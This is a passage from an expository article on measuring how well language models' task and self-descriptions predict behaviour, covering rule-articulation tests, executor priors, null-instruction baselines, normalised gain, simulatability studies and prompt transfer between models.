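Across the six models and eight tasks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.54, so models that state the rule well also tend to act well, with many exceptions in both directions. The human figures come from only seven people and one version of each task, and several of the models are smaller ones, so neither set of figures shows how the largest models of 2026 would do.

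Trial and error can produce a higher acting score than one might expect, so although Gemini seems to have learned a rule it can't express, its acting score alone doesn't prove that. By the paper's formula, a player who tried the four sizes in random order, without repeats or wasted steps, would average 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.42 when the task is to work out how many times to perform a ritual, with three possible answers. All six models scored between 0.31 and 0.48 on that task, so they may have learned nothing about its rule.

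Zheng and colleagues also found signs of copying. When there are few options, a model can be right fairly often by picking a weapon that appeared in the earlier accounts. On one task, they varied how many accounts the model read, and its acting score rose and fell with the success rate of this copying rather than with how much information the accounts contained about the rule.

A zero for stating the rule does not necessarily mean that a model misdescribed its own behaviour, because the grader compares the description with the game's hidden rule, which serves as the gold label. A model that copies weapons from the accounts and reports "I choose a weapon that worked for someone else" gets zero, even though its report is accurate. ArticulateRules first established that the model's behaviour matched the rule, so a wrong statement there was also wrong about the model. To draw the same conclusion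 from HERO'S JOURNEY, someone would have to follow each model's stated rule and compare the results with that model's own choices.

GPT-OSS-120B shows the opposite pattern, since it partly identified the rule but almost never acted on it successfully. Part of the difficulty may be carrying out a long sequence of steps. In a separate experiment, two of the other models only had to name the right weapon or procedure. On the extra-step tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy at naming was 0.27 higher than its acting score. If anything, this understates the difference, because the acting score gives some credit for second attempts, while the direct question allowed only one answer.

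### Where a failure to state the rule comes from

When a model can't state a rule that it follows, the cause may be the test, the wording or a lack of self-knowledge. For GPT-3 on ArticulateRules, the test explains little of the failure. GPT-4 judged whether each statement meant the same as the true rule, and agreed with a human about 95% of the time. The researchers also read hundreds of statements themselves, looking for a different rule that still described the model's behaviour, and found none.

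All-or-nothing grading hides some near misses. For "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", the model wrote "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'". An executor following that description would make mistakes only on strings with exactly two bats. In another case, the model identified the relevant word but reversed the rule. For "does not contain the word 'suffix'", it wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". Since "suffix" itself starts with "s", a literal executor would give the wrong label every time.

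The multiple-choice version of the test shows the wording problem more clearly, because the model only has to recognise the correct statement. Before any training on explanations, GPT-3 chose correctly between two statements 17% of the time for "does not contain" rules and 8% for "does not start with" rules. Random guessing would score about 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the model systematically favoured the wrong option, perhaps because it resembled the strings more closely or wasn't phrased as a negative. After training on multiple-choice questions about other rules, the scores rose to 92% and 73%. Those questions couldn't have taught the model the answers for these rules, so at least part of the original failure lay in how it handled the options.

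GPT-3 still could not write the rule out. One possible reason, which Sherburn and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is that fine-tuning added little more than a weighted sum of the network's final activations. That sum would be enough to produce a label, but the model couldn't use it to explain itself. If so, GPT-3 really did lack knowledge of its own rule.

But GPT-3 shouldn't have needed self-knowledge to state the rule. The prompt that asked for the rule also contained 32 labelled strings, and the researchers found that 16 were enough for a person to deduce even the hardest rule. GPT-3 therefore failed at something a person could do from the same prompt. GPT-4's 72% isn't evidence of self-knowledge either, since it could have inferred the rule from the labelled strings. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish self-knowledge from this kind of inference.

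Low scores are common in newer work too. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gave small models a few examples and asked them to explain their behaviour on three tasks, including moral judgements and refusals. Only 14–18% of the explanations matched the behaviour, far fewer than after the models were trained on explanations. That improvement is hard to interpret because training could have supplied the missing knowledge or only taught the models how to express it.

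Comparing a model with other models is a more direct test of self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues found that models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, as one would expect if each had some information about itself that the others lacked. Li and colleagues call this privileged access and ask whether it extends from a model's outputs to its internal mechanisms.

With human executors, a researcher can also check whether a good description failed because someone misread it. Hong and Roth asked participants to rate their confidence in each prediction and explain in a few sentences why they expected that answer. These explanations will often show whether a participant ignored or misunderstood the description.

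A researcher could apply these checks to the review classifier if it were a language model. Suppose it describes itself with A, leaving out the price rule. The researcher can show the 100 reviews and the classifier's labels to a different model and ask for a description. If that model also writes A, then 10 exceptions among 100 reviews may be hard to notice. If it writes B, the reviews and labels were enough to find the price rule, and the classifier failed to report it. The researcher can then ask the classifier to choose between A and B, with the reviews removed from the prompt so it can't work out the answer from them. If it reliably picks B, and does so for other hidden rules as well, it probably has the information but has trouble putting it into words.

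## How much the executor would get right without the description

If a capable language model is given a film review and has to answer "positive" or "negative", it will almost certainly judge the review's sentiment, even without instructions. A description of the task can then score very well without contributing anything. The *executor prior* is what the executor tends to output for an input regardless of the description, and a description's score includes everything the prior gets right.

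A researcher can measure the prior by replacing the description with a *null instruction* (an empty, generic or irrelevant text) and scoring the executor on the same inputs. For example, the review classifier goes by sentiment but calls any review negative if it mentions price. With no description, an executor that judges sentiment by default matches the classifier on 90 of the 100 reviews. Description A, "say whether the review is positive", also scores 90%, so it adds nothing. Description B, which includes the price rule, scores 100%, so it adds 10 points.

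### What gives a task away

The executor can sometimes infer the task from the format of the input alone. In one task from Honovich and colleagues' benchmark, each input consists of two sentences followed by a word, such as "Word: approach". There is little to do with such an input except compare how the two sentences use the word. Other inputs are ambiguous. For example, "22 10" could belong to either the addition task or the subtraction task in the same benchmark.

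Suppose an executor adds any two numbers it is given by default. With a null instruction, it scores 100% on addition and close to zero on subtraction. "Add the two numbers" therefore doesn't improve its score, while "subtract the second number from the first" improves it by nearly 100 percentage points, although both descriptions are complete and correct. A gain of zero shows that this executor didn't need the description, not that the description is wrong.

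Label names also reveal the task. An executor that reads a biography and must choose between "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" can infer that it should name the person's occupation. And many test sets are old and public, so a language model may have been trained on the dataset, or on hundreds like it. An executor's prior knowledge can even lead it to the right output when the description is incorrect, as when InstructGPT was told to add an "s" and wrote "lives" rather than "lifes".

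The oddest example is the passive-voice task, where "The authors supported the scientist" should become "The scientist was supported by the authors". In 98% of its attempts, InstructGPT described this as reversing the order of the subject and the object. The task does require that, but an executor that did nothing else would wrongly write "The scientist supported the authors". The original GPT-3 never described the task. In 24% of its attempts it wrote "The friend wrote the following output:", which only continues the prompt's story about a friend who received an instruction. Yet Honovich and colleagues found that GPT-3's instructions had the higher execution accuracy, apparently because that phrase often led the executor to rephrase the sentence in the passive.

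They don't explain why the phrase had this effect. One guess is that a short active sentence has few rewrites that keep its meaning, and the passive is one of them. The phrase wasn't a description of the passive, because it was also GPT-3's most common answer for the task of rating how similar two sentences are.

A null instruction could have helped here. For three other tasks, GPT-3's most common answer was "The friend's output was:", an equally uninformative phrase. If that phrase also produced passives, subtracting its score would have removed most of GPT-3's apparent success. If it didn't, the passives came from the exact wording of the other phrase, and a single null instruction would not have revealed the problem.

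### Choosing a null instruction

The possible null instructions control for different things. All of them remove credit for what the executor does with the input alone, and most also remove credit for something else.

| In the description's place | Example for film reviews | What else subtracting its score removes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | | Nothing |
| Generic instruction | "Write an output for every input" | The effect of a request for an output |
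| Irrelevant sentence | "The library closes early on Fridays" | The effect of having readable text there |
| Random tokens | A few words or word fragments drawn by lot | The effect of having any text there |
| Another task's description | "Give the plural of the word" | The effect of sounding like an instruction |
| Label names alone | "positive, negative" | What the executor infers from the permitted answers |

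For classification, the label names are usually the most important thing to hold constant across prompts. An executor that doesn't know the permitted answers might reply to a review with "You seem to have enjoyed the film", which scores zero. A description that happens to mention the labels would then gain perhaps 90 points, nearly all of them for the format of the answer. The simplest fix is to list the labels in every prompt, including the one with no description.

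Using another task's description as the baseline can mislead in the same direction. An executor that follows instructions will write something useless if it is given a film review and told to give a plural, so it will score lower than it would with no instruction. Subtracting that score exaggerates the gain from the description being tested. A better baseline is a description that uses the same labels but assigns them by a different rule, such as "Answer positive if the review is longer than twenty words, and negative otherwise". If the executor still scores 90% against sentiment labels, it probably isn't following descriptions at all, and its scores can't be used to tell a good description from a bad one.

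No single null instruction covers everything, so it helps to run several and report each score. If the formula takes only one score, the highest-scoring null gives the most cautious estimate of the gain. The researcher should choose that null on separate inputs, because the best of many scores on the same inputs will be partly luck.

### Raw and normalised gain

The raw gain is S(d) − S(null). The normalised gain divides this by the room left for improvement:

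(S(d) − S(null)) / (1 − S(null))

A description that raises its executor's score from 0.85 to 0.90 has a raw gain of 0.05 and a normalised gain of 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. One that raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70 has a raw gain of 0.60 and a normalised gain of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. The second description has a lower final score, but it removes two-thirds of the errors its executor would make without it, compared with one-third for the first.

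Both figures are net changes, so a rise from 85 correct answers to 90 could mean that the description fixed five errors and caused none, or that it fixed twelve and caused seven. The second case suggests that part of the description is wrong, so it helps to count the errors fixed and the errors caused separately.

The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the same executor scores only 0.95 with a verified instruction, replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.95 gives a fairer measure of the room for improvement. The description that raised the score from 0.85 to 0.90 then has a normalised gain of 0.50 instead of 0.33.

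Normalised gain becomes unstable as the null approaches 1, as results from *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) illustrate. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* has a model write a strategy for each of three unanswered questions, then combine the strategies into one instruction for the whole task. The baseline gave models a short phrase naming the task and had them reason step by step. One task was to decode seven-letter words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The normalised gains below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

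| Model | Short phrase | Written instruction | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.9% | 26.4% | 19.5 points | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 66.6% | −10.9 points | −0.48 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6% | 96.8% | 3.2 points | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0 | 0 |

The best normalised gain comes from a raw gain of only 3.2 points. The test had 625 words, so o3-mini at low effort made 40 errors with the short phrase and 20 with the instruction. That's a real improvement, but at high effort it made just 10 errors with the short phrase, so getting one more word right or wrong with the instruction would shift the normalised gain by 0.1. If the null is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, and the instruction can only match the short phrase or do worse.

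The remedy is to find inputs on which the prior fails. For a description of a model, changing the targets may be enough. In the review example, the null scores 100% against gold labels, so no description can improve on it. It scores only 90% against the classifier's own outputs, and description B can improve on that.

The short phrase in *STRATEGY-INDUCT* is a useful baseline, but it isn't a null instruction. It already names the task, so a gain over it measures what a detailed instruction adds to that name. The written instruction won 50 of the 60 comparisons with this baseline, tied three and lost seven. This is good evidence that the extra detail usually helped these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. But the detail can be advice rather than description. For the task of choosing the more sarcastic of two sentences, the instruction told the model to look for irony, exaggeration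 and satire. That may well be good advice, but the words "more sarcastic" already determine which output belongs to which input.

### Prompts that work without making sense

Two studies from 2021 gave reason to doubt that a prompt's wording explains how well a model performs. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, including some that were deliberately irrelevant or misleading. Models often learned the task just as fast with the bad prompts as with the good ones, and the words chosen for the labels mattered more than the text of the prompt. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan and colleagues reported that "null prompts", which contain only the input and a blank for the answer, could compete with carefully written ones.

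Most of these experiments involved fine-tuning the model on some labelled examples, which can teach the task whatever the prompt says, so they are weaker evidence about an executor that is given only a description. However, Webson and Pavlick also found that models already trained to follow instructions often did well with irrelevant and misleading prompts without being given any examples.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, measured how far meaningless text can raise a score. They tested *separators*, short texts placed between the input and the model's answer, for which people usually use "Answer:". For each of nine classification tasks, they drew 160 strings of random tokens, kept the one that scored best on 64 labelled examples, and tested it on other inputs. For comparison, they tested random strings without selection, and OPRO, a method in which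 a language model proposes new separators after seeing how earlier ones scored. The table shows average accuracy over the nine tasks.

| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, no selection | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 80.3 |

A typical random string did worse than "Answer:", but the best of 160 did better, and about as well as OPRO's proposals. One of these top strings, for sorting news stories by topic with a version of GPT-2, was "Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation".

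These figures show a problem with the gain formula. If the null is an unselected random string, the best random string has a normalised gain of 0.29 on GPT-2 Large and 0.24 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither string states anything about the task. A text can therefore beat a null instruction without describing the task. When a describer has kept the best of 160 candidates, a fair null is the best of 160 random strings. Against that null, OPRO gains half a point on Llama 2 and loses slightly on the other two models.

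Lu and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on school-level maths problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 38.3%, random strings averaged 37.8%, and the best random string scored 47.3%. That best score may be due to chance. The scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each test had only 64 questions. With that many questions, a score of around 38% has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 160 equally good strings could easily score ten points above the average. The average is more reliable, and it suggests that "Let's think step by step" did little for this model. But each prompt also contained five solved examples, which left less room for any phrase to help.

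These results don't show how a 2026 model would respond to a random string. The newest models in the study date from 2023, and every classification prompt included one solved example, so the executor always had information besides the separator. But testing random strings takes very little compute, so anyone scoring descriptions with a current model can check how that model responds to them.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

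In a simulatability test, the equivalent of a null instruction is a condition with no explanation. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) included one in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark in which a language model predicts another model's answers to questions on twelve safety-related topics. On average, none of the four kinds of explanation they tested led to better predictions than no explanation. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the predictor may have failed to use what they contained.

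Poché and colleagues investigated the second possibility in September 2026. They rebuilt and extended ConSim, an automated simulatability test that Poché had published with other collaborators the year before. The models being described were six public classifiers, each with its own dataset. Two datasets contain film reviews, two contain short texts that express emotions, one contains news stories, and one contains biographies that the classifier sorts by occupation. For the biographies and one of the emotion datasets, they ran separate tests on sets of three classes that the classifier tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon.

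Each run used 40 texts, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. Twenty were available as examples, and the simulator predicted the classifier's label for the other 20. The researchers did 50 runs for each setting and grouped them in fives, so each score is based on 100 predictions. Four language models acted as simulators: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4.

The barest prompt stated the classification task and listed the class names. A fuller one added the 20 examples with the classifier's labels. Other prompts also included one of three kinds of explanation:

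- *Concepts* are lists of words that summarise patterns in the classifier's internal activity, with a note of whether each pattern counts for or against a class.
- *Attributions* pick out the words in an example that most influenced its label.
- *Rationales* are written justifications for the label.

The concept lists come closest to a task description, because they apply to every input and not just to one example.

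With the barest prompt, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprisingly high, because half the classifier's answers in the test are wrong, so always giving the gold label would score only 0.5. If r and w are again the shares of the classifier's correct answers and errors that a simulator matches, the score is 0.5r + 0.5w. A score of 0.7 requires w to be 0.4 if r = 1, and higher if r is lower. So on these datasets the simulators reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier.

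They presumably did so because some texts mislead almost everyone. A classifier and a simulator can both misclassify a sarcastic review, and if the gold label is itself a mistake, the classifier's "error" may be the sensible answer. Oversampling errors is still a good idea, but it doesn't guarantee that an executor who knows only the task will score 50%, so the researcher has to measure that score.

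On IMDB, one of the film review datasets, the simulators behaved more like the ideal executor in the review example. With the most basic prompt, all four judged sentiment very well, matching the gold labels more than 90% of the time. But they agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time whatever the prompt contained, so they were learning almost nothing about it.

Explanations made little difference elsewhere too. Three of the four simulators averaged between 0.64 and 0.68, and concepts generally raised scores by one to three points over the matching prompt without an explanation. Over a baseline of 0.65, three points is a normalised gain of 0.09. Attributions reliably helped only one of those three simulators, and rationales reliably helped none. Llama 3.1, the weakest simulator, mostly did worse with explanations than with the examples alone.

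For any two kinds of prompt, the simulators gave the same answers on 77% to 90% of the texts, so most answers stayed the same whether or not the prompt included an explanation. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's label, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

Two methods of finding concepts for the dentist, physician and surgeon classes both averaged 0.712 on those classes, although they produced very different concepts. For "dentist", the first concept from one method consisted of words such as "Dentistry", "teeth" and "board-certified", and counted in favour of the class. The first concept from the other method consisted of words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and counted against it. Most people would find the first list far more helpful. The second isn't necessarily a bad explanation, since the classifier may really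 treat academic words as evidence against "dentist". But if two such different texts get the same score, the score gives the researcher little information about either of them.

The gains were clearest on sets of similar emotions, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The simulators did worse on these sets without explanations, which left more room for improvement. This fits the paper's hypothesis that simulators rely mostly on what they already know about the task, and that explanations cause smaller changes.

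Poché and colleagues note that their results don't establish that simulators ignore explanations. A simulator's answer may have stayed the same because the explanation supported it, or because the explanation contained too little information to justify a change. The study's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and the tasks had probably appeared in their training data. A larger model that reasons about the evidence might be much better at distinguishing the correct label from the one the classifier would give.

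### Hiding the label names

To guard against this shortcut, ConSim replaced the class names with neutral labels such as Class_0 and Class_1. A simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but without examples or an explanation it can't work out which label means "surgeon", so it should score no better than chance.

However, an explanation can reveal the hidden class names. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation called *classes-as-concepts*, in which the only concept for each class is the name of the class. When the prompt shows the real names, this explains "surgeon" with "surgeon", and it scored just 0.002 above no explanation. When the prompt hides them, the simulator can learn from the explanation that Class_0 is "surgeon". In that setting, classes-as-concepts scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best genuine method.

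The best genuine method therefore gained about 0.116 over no explanation under neutral labels. By itself that looks respectable, and much better than the one to three points with real names. But a plain key to the labels gained more, so the whole of the improvement could have come from working out which label was which. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a list that includes "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well. (*Leakage-adjusted simulatability*, an earlier score, deals with the related case of an explanation that reveals the output for the input it explains.)

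Whether this should count as cheating depends on what the description is for. For someone who has only the labels Class_0 and Class_1 and wants to know what the classifier does, "Class_0 means surgeon" is a correct and useful task description. But it doesn't show how this classifier differs from any other that sorts the same biographies, which is what Poché and colleagues wanted the explanations to convey. For that purpose, the null instruction should include what the labels mean, and only a gain beyond that should count.

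### Using another model's explanation as the baseline

A no-explanation baseline accounts for what the executor already knew, but an explanation can also help by supplying facts about the task that have little to do with the described model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes an experiment that separates the two.

The models described were three small open ones that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models could decline to answer. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and the model's answer, and predicted the same model's answer to a second question about the passage. It then predicted again after also receiving an explanation of the first answer. The gains below are percentage-point increases in exact matches over 1,204 pairs of questions.

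| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

These gains are far larger than those in Poché and colleagues' study, which is a good reason not to conclude that language models can't use explanations. The settings differ in many ways, including predictor size and kind of task, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The gains are also net of cases where the explanation made a prediction worse. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted the answer "El Temür", but after reading the model's reasoning it predicted that the model would decline to answer.

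The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning had raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and it raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit carried over to the other models, which suggests that it came mostly from information about the passage and the questions. The remaining 5.8 points are a better estimate of how much the reasoning revealed about Llama itself, but still a rough one, because the three models may not be equally easy to predict.

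The same comparison works for descriptions of whole tasks. To test a description of the review classifier, a researcher could train a second sentiment classifier on different data, have the describer describe it, and use that description as the null. If the null predicts the first classifier's outputs just as well, the original description probably conveyed only the task. But if both classifiers learned the price rule, both descriptions could mention it and the gain would be zero, even though the original description included what the researcher was looking for. The researcher could detect this by checking how often the two classifiers agree on reviews that mention price.

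## How the score depends on the model that follows the description

Subtracting a null instruction's score removes credit for what the executor does without a description. But an executor can also depart from the description it is given. It may correct a mistake, fill a gap, take a phrase in an unintended sense, lack the necessary skill or fall back on a habit. The score therefore depends on both the description and the executor, and is better written as S(d, E) than S(d).

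### A wrong description that scored well and a usable one that failed

When Honovich and colleagues had InstructGPT describe the pluralisation task, 24% of its instructions were "Add 's' to the end of each word". The model following this instruction often produced the correct plural anyway, such as "lives", and InstructGPT's instructions for the task scored close to the human-written ones.

For antonyms, 60% of its instructions were "Reverse the input" and another 11% were "Reverse the word". These instructions failed because the executor reversed the letters instead of the meaning. For the benchmark pair "won" and "lost", reversing the letters of "won" gives "now" instead of "lost".

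The low score is a fair measure of "Reverse the input" as an instruction, since many people would reverse the letters too. It is a less fair measure of what the describer had inferred, because InstructGPT may have identified the outputs as opposites and then produced a poor word for the relation. A researcher could test this by giving the describer two clearer versions, "reverse the letters" and "give the opposite meaning", and prompting it to select the intended one.

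The same executor interpreted one description generously and the other literally, so a researcher can't correct for generous interpretation by subtracting a fixed number of points.

Gaps in a description have a similar effect. "Translate the word" names no language, so its score on a Spanish dataset depends on whether the executor chooses Spanish. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) offers some evidence of how much models differ in the instructions they need. The study shortened prompts for one model at a time, then ran them on the other models. Prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B still met the original requirements 96.7% of the time, on average, across five other models, compared with 88.8% for Mistral Small 24B. When the study allowed more randomness in the outputs, the prompts for these two models became even shorter and worked less well on the other models.

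### Why very strong and very weak executors can both hide errors

Suppose a description, read literally, gives the target on a share c of the inputs. On those inputs, the executor produces the target with frequency f. On the others, it produces the target anyway with frequency g, by correcting the description or by luck. Then

S(d, E) = cf + (1 − c)g

For a correct description c is 1, so the score is just f. If f is the same for both descriptions, the correct one leads the flawed one by

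f − [cf + (1 − c)g] = (1 − c)(f − g)

The factor 1 − c is how often the flawed description is wrong. The factor f − g depends on the executor, and it can fall to zero in two ways.

Suppose 80 of 100 test nouns take a plain "s", so c is 0.8 for "Add 's' to the end of each word". With a capable and perfectly literal executor, f is 1 and g is 0, and "Give the plural of the word" leads by 20 points. If the executor nearly always writes the correct plural whatever the instruction, f might be 0.98 and g 0.90, and the lead falls to 1.6 points. If the executor can hardly do the task, f might be 0.05 and g 0, and the lead is one point. The two descriptions nearly tie in both of the last two cases, but their scores are high with the second executor and low with the third.

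Early language models were the worst at following instructions. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2 instructions such as "Write the fourth word of the following sentence". They refined the wording by hand and accepted any answer that began correctly, but GPT-2 found the right word only 2.0% of the time, while always answering "the" would have scored 6.4%. When asked to find a particular character, GPT-2 scored 1.3%, compared with 13.8% for always answering "e".

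GPT-2 listed all the nouns in a sentence correctly 9.0% of the time, but only 3.5% when the instruction restricted the list, for instance to plural nouns beginning with a vowel. When asked to find a word or character, it repeated the sentence or the whole instruction about half the time. Anyone using GPT-2 as an executor would have concluded that a correct and complete description was worthless. When Honovich and colleagues, who included Levy, introduced their score two years later, they expected correct instructions to do well provided the executor was sufficiently powerful.

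Current models are far better, and the strongest are also less sensitive to wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each of the 541 requests in IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They counted a request as passed only if the model satisfied the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the originals to 78.4% by this standard, and Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

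Those figures overstate the effect of wording, because six of the nine variants add a requirement or change the task. The other three only reword the request. GPT-5 satisfied the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B 41.4% of the time. So of the requests each model got right in the original wording, GPT-5 failed at least one rewording on about 6%, and Qwen3 0.6B on about 29%.

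This makes GPT-5 the better executor for comparing two descriptions that mean the same thing, because less of the difference between their scores will come from phrasing. GPT-5 may not be better at exposing a wrong description, though. An executor should ignore changes in wording but respond to changes in meaning, and one that writes "lives" instead of "lifes" when told to add an "s" isn't responding to the meaning. A researcher can test this separately by altering the rule. If the executor still writes "cats" when told to add "en" to each word, its scores on plurals are weak evidence about the descriptions.

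### Descriptions that go against the executor's habits

When the targets are a described model's outputs, the executor's corrections can lower an accurate description's score. Suppose a small model adds "s" to every word and so writes "lifes". The description "Add 's' to the end of each word" is then exactly right, but it scores lower if the executor writes "lives". Similarly, description B of the review classifier includes the rule about price, but an executor that keeps judging by sentiment will score 90% with it, the same as with description A.

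*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow instructions that conflict with what they usually learn in training. It has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. One type lists easy questions and requires the model to get a set number wrong. Another asks for deliberate flaws, such as one typing error in the first sentence and two in the second. The table shows some of the English scores.

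| Model | Deliberately wrong answers | Deliberate flaws in the text |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, non-reasoning version | 21.9 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

Getting exactly five questions out of ten wrong also requires keeping count, so habit may not explain every failure. DeepSeek V3.1's score of zero is odd, because it scored 26.2 on the Chinese versions. But the differences between models are large, and a model that follows ordinary instructions well may not follow these well. The non-reasoning Qwen3 model, for example, ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*.

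All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. These results are a reason to test the executor on deliberate mistakes before using it to score descriptions of a model that makes mistakes. Letting the executor reason before it answers seems worth trying, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did much better on both types.

### Moving a prompt to another model

In a transfer experiment, researchers take a prompt that works well on one model, run it unchanged on another, and compare the result with that of a simpler prompt on the second model. Most of the prompts in these experiments come from an automatic search that kept whatever scored best on one model, so they probably depend on that model more than an ordinary description would.

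Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, used a search method called AutoPrompt to find five-token strings that get a model to complete facts, such as where Dante was born. The strings found for BERT-base, an early language model, scored 50.1% on BERT-base and 47.0% on a larger version of BERT, but only 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. Some of that drop reflects GPT-2's weakness, since it scored only 11.4% with strings found for GPT-2 itself. Across all 15 models, BERT-base's strings averaged 26.9%, the same score as always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact.

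Using a second model in the search sometimes helped. When BERT-base proposed the strings and T5-large, a different type of model, chose among them, the average rose to 29.5%. When T5-large proposed the strings and a version of GPT-2 chose, the average was 16.0%, lower than with T5-large alone. The strings that worked on more models also contained more real English words, which is weak evidence that descriptions in ordinary sentences may work across models too.

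Modern prompts still don't transfer reliably between models, even though they are readable. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles. They ran the best prompt from each of seven models on the other models in the study, for a total of 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

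One method raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 7.6 points, from 26.3%, the largest gain for any model using its own prompt. Flash Lite's prompt made five of the seven other models worse, but the prompt from Jev 1.13, a much weaker model, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, which is higher than the 16.3% average for the best method of optimising prompts on DeepSeek itself.

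In the chess results, every model started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move," which already describes the task completely. The optimised prompts add advice, examples and formatting, none of which changes the right answer. So a prompt's score can rise or fall by several points when it is moved to another model, even though the task it describes is the same. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, and the researchers picked each model's prompt by its score on the test puzzles, which inflates its score on that model.

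Other studies find everything from a clear benefit to slight harm:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks. They usually beat the initial prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and the models gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the items.
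- In *APO-DD* (2026), the task was to separate the conversations in a group chat. One set of prompts optimised for Qwen3.5 9B consistently helped that model, but on Gemma 4 12B it mostly did worse than the starting prompt. Another set almost always helped Gemma too.
- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) looked for prompts that make creative writing more varied. Prompts found on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave Qwen3 1.7B only 64–67% of the increase in variety that its own prompts did. However, Qwen3 1.7B's prompts improved two larger Qwen models on every measure.

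A stronger executor doesn't always score higher with the same text. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), prompts optimised for a mid-tier "Flash" model raised the larger "Pro" model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%, while Flash reached 91%.

A lower score on a new executor is therefore weak evidence that a description is wrong. A score that stays high across several executors is better evidence that the description contains the necessary information, but the executors may share a tendency. If five models all turn "Add 's' to the end of each word" into correct plurals, their agreement reflects the English usage they learned in training.

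### When the describer is also the executor

Honovich and colleagues acknowledged that using InstructGPT both to write and to follow the instructions could favour its own instructions, but in their preliminary experiments no other model followed instructions as well. Their choice was reasonable in 2022, but there is much less reason to repeat it now that many capable models are available.

A model might do better with its own descriptions because it interprets a phrase the same way when writing and following it, or because it makes the same mistakes in both roles. The antonym case shows that this advantage isn't automatic, since InstructGPT wrote "Reverse the input" and then misinterpreted it. Human-written instructions also scored far higher than InstructGPT's even with InstructGPT as the executor, so any advantage was much too small to close that gap. It could easily affect the ranking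 of two describers with similar scores, though.

With two models, a researcher can estimate the advantage by having each follow both sets of descriptions. If d₁ and d₂ are the descriptions that models 1 and 2 wrote, and E₁ and E₂ are the same models as executors, the average home advantage is

½ [S(d₁, E₁) + S(d₂, E₂) − S(d₁, E₂) − S(d₂, E₁)]

Suppose model 1's descriptions score 70 with model 1 and 60 with model 2, while model 2's descriptions score 66 with model 2 and 62 with model 1. The home advantage is (70 + 66 − 60 − 62)/2, or 7 points. If one model is generally better at writing or following descriptions, its extra points cancel out in this calculation.

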